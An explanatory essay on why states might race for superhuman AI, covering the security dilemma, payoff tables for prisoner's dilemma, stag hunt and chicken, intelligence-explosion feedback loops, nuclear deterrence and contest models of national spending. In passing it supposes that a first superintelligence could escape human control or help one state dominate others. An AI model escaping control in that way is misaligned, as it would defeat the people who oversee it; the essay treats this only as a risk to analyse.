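# Why states would race for superhuman AI: rivalry, national investment and the game theory of competition

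## What is the competition about, and who is competing?

States competing over superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) are each trying to obtain machines that outperform people at intellectual work before another state does. New weapons, new industries and better AI all come out of research, so if machines could do research better than people can, the first state to have them would advance faster than the others, perhaps much faster. A government that believes a rival may soon have such machines therefore has a reason to put money, electricity and talent into getting them itself. The same belief could also lead it to obstruct the rival or offer it a bargain, and the argument doesn't establish which of these three responses is wisest.

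### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US policy institute RAND, requires only that it can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A government that uses the lower standard will expect AGI sooner than one that uses the higher.

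Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that the gap between it and people might be as large as the gap between people and frogs. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research projects with little or no human direction. A program that could only improve other AI programs would qualify, even though it wouldn't be an AGI, and it might be enough for the argument above.

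In an arms race, states build up their military strength in response to one another, each going faster than it would without a rival. The phrase "AI race" borrows from this somewhat loosely, since most AI is a commercial product. In formal models of AI competition, "racing" has the narrower meaning of speeding up by sacrificing safety, as opposed to restraint, which means keeping to a slower and safer pace. A state can spend heavily on AI without racing in this narrower sense, as long as it funds safety as well as speed.

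The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Donald Trump instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with the new term. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the phrase already had a technical meaning. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. Also on 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments about controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026),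 the White House also said that President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to use the term.

### What it means for a state to race

The rivalry is chiefly between the United States and China. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, focuses mainly on those two countries, and Rendall and his co-authors also place them at the forefront. Smaller efforts exist in many other countries. Rendall's paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

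Companies do most of the frontier work. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. In their simplified model, countries guide the choices, and a country can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. Real governments have less direct means of influence, and "a state races" can refer to the use of any of them.

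A government can fund AI development through grants, purchases or public computing centres. It can also quickly grant permits for data centres and power stations, or drop rules that slow developers down. Another option is to hinder rivals. Successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to deny strategic competitors important technology, which may widen a lead without making any American laboratory faster. Finally, a government can take direct control. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

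Some writers long expected direct government control to be the normal outcome. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an early essay on the question, quotes Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, predicting that governments would probably outspend any private company once they took superhuman machines seriously. The essay allows for exceptions. Officials might not foresee the breakthrough, or the developers might hide or move to a country that would leave them alone.

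Firms compete whether or not their governments urge them on, so a state that wants to hold back from the race would have to restrain its companies. If those companies are already cutting corners to beat each other, a government that does nothing allows the race to continue.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the technical half of the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and welcomed the prospect. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though he added the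 condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. His famous passage on the intelligence explosion discusses machines and their makers but does not mention rival states.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought rivalry into the discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that governments could not prevent superhuman intelligence, even if all of them understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. His reason was that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, so a country that forbids the advance merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Vinge asserted this more than he showed it. He did not consider a ban under which countries could check one another's compliance, and if such a ban is feasible, his conclusion no longer follows.

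By 2009, several authors had called for regulation to slow AI development, and others had replied, much as Vinge had, that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. Some of them pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear technology, and so whether that history is a good guide. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to arms races, starting from programs that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research.

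The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the prize as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first might take over the world, and for the point that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining such a lead.

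### The security dilemma

Vinge's argument does not require any state to want conquest. International relations scholars had already described how fear can lead states to compete even without that aim. In the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second responds in kind. The classic treatment is *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978).

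A country that fears invasion may buy tanks. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the tanks are for defence or attack, so it buys tanks as well. The first country now has evidence that it was right to be afraid. With no higher authority to enforce a promise between them, both end up poorer and no safer. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, credits him with explaining how states with basically compatible aims still drift into competition and war.

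According to Jervis, the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. It is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and the two postures look alike.

### Three games

Each table below shows a game between two states, A and B, which choose at the same time between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

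In the **prisoner's dilemma**, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. B faces the same payoffs, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they restrained. Good intentions and better information do not help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Vinge took this situation for granted.

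If the payoff for racing against a restrained opponent drops from 4 to 2, the game becomes a **coordination game**, also called a stag hunt.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second name comes from a story that Jervis also uses. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but each can leave to catch a rabbit by himself. The stag is worth more, so nobody wants to leave unless he expects somebody else to. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint (hunting the stag) and mutual racing (chasing rabbits), and which one the players reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance A gives to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If each state thinks there is only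 a 40 per cent chance that the other will restrain, both can end up racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

The **game of chicken** is the prisoner's dilemma with a disastrous payoff for mutual racing, 0 instead of 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The usual picture is two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A state prefers to race only if the other holds back. In the two stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way, and each side wants to be the one that races. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random. With these numbers, if B holds back with probability *p*, racing is worth 4*p* to A and restraint is worth 1 + 2*p*, so A is indifferent when *p* is one half. If both states race half the time, they collide in a quarter of cases.

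The threshold is one half in both of the last two games. A state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back will hold back too in the coordination game, but will race in chicken. Reassuring a rival therefore solves the problem in the coordination game but can invite exploitation in chicken, where a state gains by convincing its rival that it will race.

Changing one payoff was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into either of the other games. Jervis argued that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little, being exploited does little harm, mutual cooperation is worth a lot and its absence does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Much of the disagreement among formal models of an AI race is over which payoff table, and which numbers in it, fit the case.

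### Three beliefs behind the argument

The case for investing heavily in AI because a rival may get there first requires three beliefs to be true: that superhuman research capacity is possible soon, that being first matters greatly, and that the rival is trying. If a minister gave each a 60 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 22 per cent. That might still be enough to change a defence budget, but people often speak of "the race" with much more confidence than that.

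Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose answers implied an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the expected dates have moved closer quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. These are opinions, and opinion on this subject has a mixed history. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he acknowledged that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. For a government, "soon" also means near enough that a programme begun now would affect who gets the machines.

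President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A more careful version of this claim concerns the first-mover advantage, the difference in value between getting a technology first and getting it second. Abraham and colleagues write *A* for the first country's payoff and *B* for the other's, so the advantage is *A* − *B*. They make *B* positive because a country that comes second can still adopt the technology. If *B* is nearly as large as *A*, a state gains little by hurrying and could let its rival bear the cost of inventing the technology. The main dispute is whether an AI lead would grow or fade. Abraham and colleagues also assume that *A* is positive, which someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape control would deny.

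The evidence on whether China intends to race to superintelligence is contested. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that it is racing, judging by its public words and conduct. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. But public conduct is weak evidence about a secret programme, and a mistake in either direction would do serious harm. A government that believes its rival is racing can also make that true by acting on the belief. If Washington speeds up because it thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing may feel compelled to race, and American officials will then take this as proof that they were right.

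## Why would a rival's machine researchers matter more than an ordinary technological lead?

How much more it is worth to be first in AI than second depends on whether the lead lasts. Most technological leads fade because rivals buy the product, hire the engineers or work out the method themselves, while the leader finds each new improvement harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady. A lead in automated research might not fade in the same way, because the leader would have more research capacity with which to extend it.

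The argument is that machine researchers can be copied, so a state that has them could do research faster. Faster research would speed up progress in AI itself, and then in weapons, industry and intelligence gathering. The argument could fail at any of these steps.

### From copies to faster research

A country needs more than twenty years to raise and train each physicist. An automated researcher may be very expensive to create, but its developer can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called such a workforce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

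*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its argument on growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year. The inputs are rough. For 2022 to 2024, growth in computation alone could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

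If growth is this fast, AI could go from a minor contributor to the main one very quickly. Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year while the human contribution stays the same. If we count the human contribution as 1, total research effort goes from 1.01 to 1.1, then 2, then 11. It rises by 9 per cent in the first year and by 450 per cent in the third.

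MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

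MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machine researchers to speed up fields such as mathematics and computer science the most, because these rely heavily on reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes to experiments, construction and other work that nobody can speed up, and machines do everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. If *s* is one half, the speed-up can never exceed twofold, however large *k* is. A tenfold speed-up requires *s* to be below one tenth.

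### What a six-month lead would be worth

Suppose automated research is ten times as fast as research was before, and a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader. When the leader switches on its automated researchers, the follower is half a year of ordinary progress behind. By the time the follower switches on its own six months later, the leader has made another five years of ordinary progress. The same six-month delay now leaves the follower five years of ordinary progress behind.

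If the follower can copy all of the leader's work after four months, whether by spying or by reading what the leader publishes, it is never more than four months behind. At ten times the former pace, that is still 40 months of progress. A limit on speed makes more difference. If experiments and factories hold both sides to a twofold speed-up, the six-month lead amounts to only one year of progress at the former pace.

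| Speed-up | Follower's delay | Gap, in progress at the former pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenfold | 6 months | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 4 months, by copying | 3 years 4 months |
| Twofold | 6 months | 1 year |
| Twofold | 4 months, by copying | 8 months |

The figures in the table hold only if the follower gets automated researchers of its own and can make full use of what it copies. If it never gets them, a tenfold speed-up widens the gap by nine years every calendar year. A state that stole the leader's software but had a tenth of its chips could run only about a tenth as many researchers.

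The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same tenfold figure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He observes that a decade of progress every year would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if progress never sped up further. He also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

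### When AI improves AI

So far the speed-up has been constant, but it could increase if automated researchers work on AI. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), describe three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help manufacture more chips. The loops run at different speeds. Ord estimates that a new way of training models takes months, while replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. A rapid intelligence explosion would therefore probably begin in software.

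Economists often describe such a loop with the equation *Ȧ* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *A* is AI capability, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it increases and *k* is a constant. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, capability heads towards infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, though the equation would stop fitting reality before then.

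Copying AI researchers increases the labour in the equation. Let *A* now stand for how efficiently AI uses computing power, and *C* for the computing power devoted to research. AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, so better software means more researchers on the same chips. But researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find, at a rate *β*. With computing power held constant, *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

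Ord objects that this model treats feedback as instantaneous. Somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. Singular growth requires infinitely many generations in a finite period. That is mathematically possible if the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, since the total is then four years. But training a model or building a factory probably takes some minimum amount of time. Ord expects growth to accelerate while the generation time is falling, settle into a very fast exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

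Suppose AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A leader six months ahead would have algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress were ten times as fast, the same six-month lead would make them 243 times as efficient. But the rival would start to catch up as the leader's algorithms neared their limit, assuming both face the same limit. An enormous gap might therefore last only a few years, and the leader would gain something permanent only if it used that time to do something its rival could not undo.

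AI researchers are divided on whether any of this will happen. Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of AI reaching human level, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. These answers had hardly changed since 2016. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad argue that the argument relies on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists this objection alongside shortages of computing power and limits on self-improvement.

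### How much AI research do machines do already?

AI companies have the best evidence on this question, but they publish little of it and have an interest in the answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research output may have changed by a very different amount, and the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

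Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (Favaro and Clark, 2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of research, especially when AI makes long programs easy to write. Anthropic also reported a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold in the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found lower estimates, between 1.4-fold and twofold. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, consider their size hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

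Test results are also mixed. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training computation. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to be greater than one:

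(return to research effort) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

They set the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the third, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index must therefore make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. They roughly estimate the increase at 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

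A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9 per cent, each point of progress leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. If these numbers are right, AI already amplifies its developers' efforts, but the effect dies away unless they keep adding people and chips.

The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop was already self-sustaining. If research effort is growing faster, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests, the threshold would rise again. Cunningham and colleagues stress the uncertainty, but note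 that the 9 per cent figure has been rising and so do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop could also start and then stall. AI might automate everything in research except judging which ideas to pursue, and human judgement would then limit the speed of progress. Experiments could also limit it, since by one estimate they took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. Some improvements also run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress.

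### From better AI to national power

Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for national power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output. A computer can often check quickly whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI might become superb at that kind of work but remain mediocre at running a shipyard. Early economic evidence gives reason for caution. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

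If the capabilities are broad, the advantages would reinforce one another. Higher output would pay for more chips, and more chips would run more AI researchers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a side with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. In separate work, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect such a state to gain: explosive growth, weapons that others cannot defend against, protection from nuclear attack, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system through information.

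More modest military uses could matter too. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon, another political scientist, examines better targeting and hacking the computer systems that an enemy's forces depend on. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks and disable its rival's networks could make its conventional forces much stronger, at least for a time. If both sides had this ability, neither could trust its own equipment, and Fearon thinks this might make them slightly less willing to start a war.

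Fearon doubts that brilliant designs would quickly turn into power. If an AI worked out how to make swarms of drones cooperate perfectly, people would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small decisions, often with conflicting interests, and an army would then have to learn to use the drones. He suspects that the largest military gain would go to whichever country best used AI to reorganise its defence industry, and that success in this would depend more on government and society than on the AI. If he is right, the twofold rows of the table are a better guide to military power than the tenfold ones.

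### Could the lead become decisive?

Bostrom and others hold that the first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon thinks this unlikely as long as other states have well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this deterrent, a richer or cleverer adversary would still need to destroy all the weapons before anyone could fire them or stop almost every one that was fired.

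A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably calculate the chance of success. The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its launchers at random. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave 15 warheads. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a first strike that effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

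Even a perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia's worries about American missile defences already appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds. One reply to him is that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people asking whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it is not evidence that a decisive advantage is possible.

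Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because his countermeasures take years to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, imagines the United States with a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In that situation, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The essay argues that weapons technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their arsenals in time, but that automated military research could leave them too little time to do so. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very rapid progress could leave states dangerously vulnerable for a period, although they believe the constraints on a decisive advantage would remain strong.

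How serious this is depends on how much faster the leader can design and build weapons. If it can do so ten times as fast as before, a rival six months behind has to protect its arsenal against weapons five years ahead of its own. If the need for factories, sensors and trained crews limits the speed-up to twofold, the rival's weapons are only a year behind, and a state that already has submarines at sea can probably cope with that. Some countermeasures, such as disconnecting command systems from outside networks, need no new technology.

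If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest and from coercion over its vital interests. But most countries have no nuclear weapons and are much less protected, and a nuclear state could still lose territory it cares about less. A lead in AI could therefore be very valuable without being decisive. Governments that believe a lead would be decisive may also act on that belief, even if it is mistaken, for example by attacking the leader's AI programme.

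### How far ahead is the leader, and would the lead last?

In September 2025, Mueller described the United States as the global leader in developing frontier models. In an October 2026 interview, Homeland Security Newswire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman called the United States and China the only major players and said that Europe had a passable model but was not competing for the lead.

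The gap is usually measured in test scores, but this argument depends on the gap in time. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough conversion. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and training computation growing 4.5-fold, the frontier should gain about 17 points a year on the Epoch index, so a model five points behind would be three or four months behind. The choice of scale can also make a gap appear to grow or stay the same. Ord notes that the progress of chess programs looks roughly linear in the usual Elo ratings but exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Comparing released models can also understate the lead of a company that is using a better one internally.

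Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit how far behind a country can fall. Any government with enough chips can run the best one available, even if its own laboratories are weak. A leader's software advantage over such a government can therefore be no larger than the gap between the best open model and the best secret one.

Espionage could narrow the gap further, and some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think it would make any advantage short-lived. Mueller suggests in the Perry World House and RAND collection that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans get to AGI first, stealing what it can, and then putting the technology to better use. This would suit a government that believed its advantage lay in applying AI rather than inventing it. The strategy becomes riskier as research speeds up, because each month of delay leaves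 the follower further behind.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), gives a historical reason to take such a strategy seriously. He argues that in past industrial revolutions the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gained the most, even when another country had more impressive inventions. A government that accepted this might put more money into training engineers and less into reaching the frontier first. But people did the research in Ding's cases, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that could take over the work of inventing its successors.

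Furman doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares frontier models to ever-faster cars. The difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver but to hardly anyone else, and he thinks most users will increasingly manage with models well short of the best. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, which are also the fields in which a rival's lead would worry a government most.

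## How much would a state spend if it believed this?

A government that takes the argument seriously still has to decide how much to spend. Its defence ministry may see a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI lead would do the country enormous harm. The ministry can't tell from that alone whether to ask for $5 billion or $500 billion, because the value of its spending depends on how much the rival spends. Gordon Tullock introduced economists' standard model for such problems in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a paper about people who spend money competing for a favour that only one of them can get.

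### A contest between two states

In Tullock's contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A state that spends $3 billion against a rival's $1 billion has a three-in-four chance of winning, and neither side gets its money back.

Let *V* be what a state has at stake: its credence that the race is real (the probability it gives to this), multiplied by the loss it would suffer from coming second. If A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A's expected gain from taking part is

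*V*<sub>A</sub> × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

An extra dollar raises A's chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup>. A should keep spending until *V*<sub>A</sub> × *y*/(*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> equals 1, since any dollar after that costs more than it is worth. B makes the same calculation. If both stakes equal *V*, both sides spend the same amount, so the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1 and each spends *V*/4. Together they spend half of *V*, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent a single dollar.

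Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that losing the race would cost it $40 trillion. Its *V* is then $4 trillion, and if its rival believes the same, each spends $1 trillion over the course of the race. These inputs are invented, but someone who thinks the race matters could plausibly expect a loss of $40 trillion. The United States would lose roughly that much if its output were permanently 4 per cent lower, with future losses discounted at 3 per cent a year. The figure would be much larger for anyone who expects the winner to dominate the world, and smaller for anyone who shares Furman's doubt that the race has a finish line.

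Spending rises in proportion to both the credence and the loss. A minister who thought each of the argument's three beliefs was 60 per cent likely to be true, and so gave about 22 per cent to all three together, would arrive at $2.2 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

### When only one side believes it

If the stakes differ, the two sides spend in proportion to them. A spends *V*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>*V*<sub>B</sub>/(*V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, and B spends *V*<sub>A</sub>*V*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. Suppose B fears the same $40 trillion loss but thinks it only 2.5 per cent likely, so that its stake is $1 trillion. The third row of the table shows the result. All sums are in trillions of dollars.

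| | A's stake | B's stake | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both convinced | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| B half convinced | 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 67% |
| B sceptical | 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| B sceptical, A more alarmed | 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |

If A persuades a sceptical B that the stakes are as high as A thinks, A spends $0.36 trillion more and its chance of winning drops from 80 to 50 per cent. A's expected gain, net of its own spending, falls from $2.56 trillion to $1 trillion.

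Nti (1999) showed in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* that this pattern is general. When the underdog, the side with less at stake, comes to value the prize more, both sides spend more. When the favourite comes to value it more, that side spends more but the underdog spends less. In the last row, B cuts its spending almost in half because A is more alarmed.

A might even prefer a sceptical rival to a disarmament agreement. If both sides believed in the race but agreed to spend almost nothing on it, each would have an even chance of winning a $4 trillion prize, for an expected value of $2 trillion. That is twice what A gets from an all-out contest, but less than the $2.56 trillion A can expect while B remains unconvinced.

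A government that followed this reasoning would build quietly and say publicly that AI was overrated. But a democracy has to persuade its legislature to fund the programme, usually in public, where its rival can follow the debate. The spending would also alert the rival, since few governments would see another state spend $640 billion on AI and still think it unimportant. B's stake is therefore unlikely to stay at $1 trillion for long.

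Shulman, who had examined the arms-control analogy in 2009, sees an advantage in telling the rival early. In Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he argues that states are more likely to reach an agreement if they understand the stakes in advance and have time to work out how to enforce it. He expects a "mad scramble" if they discover late that somebody might gain overwhelming power. He also thinks each bloc would dislike being helpless more than it would like to dominate, so there are deals that both would prefer to an uncertain race. So whether A should keep quiet depends on how long it expects B's doubts to last.

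### How much the answer depends on the formula

The trillion-dollar figure assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody knows whether AI research works that way. One common variant raises each side's spending to a power *r* before calculating the shares. With equal stakes, each side then spends *rV*/4. If *r* is one half, money affects the outcome only weakly, and each side spends $0.5 trillion. If *r* is 2, a small advantage in spending matters a lot, and each side spends $2 trillion, which is all it could expect to gain from the contest.

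Tullock's rule also implies that a state spending nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends one dollar. This is hard to believe if the state has good universities and rich technology companies. In a 1989 note on contests, Hirshleifer pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio. If so, a state's first few billion dollars may change the odds so little that spending nothing is the better choice.

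The two sides may also get different results from the same money. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) calls this a difference in strength and studies it alongside differences in what the players have at stake. Suppose both states again have $4 trillion at stake, but export controls on chips mean that B's dollar buys only a quarter as much progress as A's. Each then spends $0.64 trillion, and A wins 80 per cent of the time. A gets the same odds as it would against a sceptical rival, without hiding anything, although the controls reduce sales and would probably provoke retaliation.

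An AI programme, unlike a bomb programme, can earn back some of its cost. If commercial use returns half of every dollar, the net cost of competing halves and each side's spending doubles, from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Much of a country's spending on data centres would be useful even if there turned out to be no race.

### Patent races

The contest model doesn't include time, so it can't show what happens when one side pulls ahead. In a patent race, firms compete to make a discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward.

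In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled firms that each pay once for a research programme. A larger programme tends to succeed sooner, but the date is random. If A's programme succeeds at a rate of 20 per cent a year and B's at 5 per cent, A is first 80 per cent of the time. Tullock's rule gives the same odds if the rate is proportional to spending, so the rule is reasonable when discoveries arrive at random and meet that condition.

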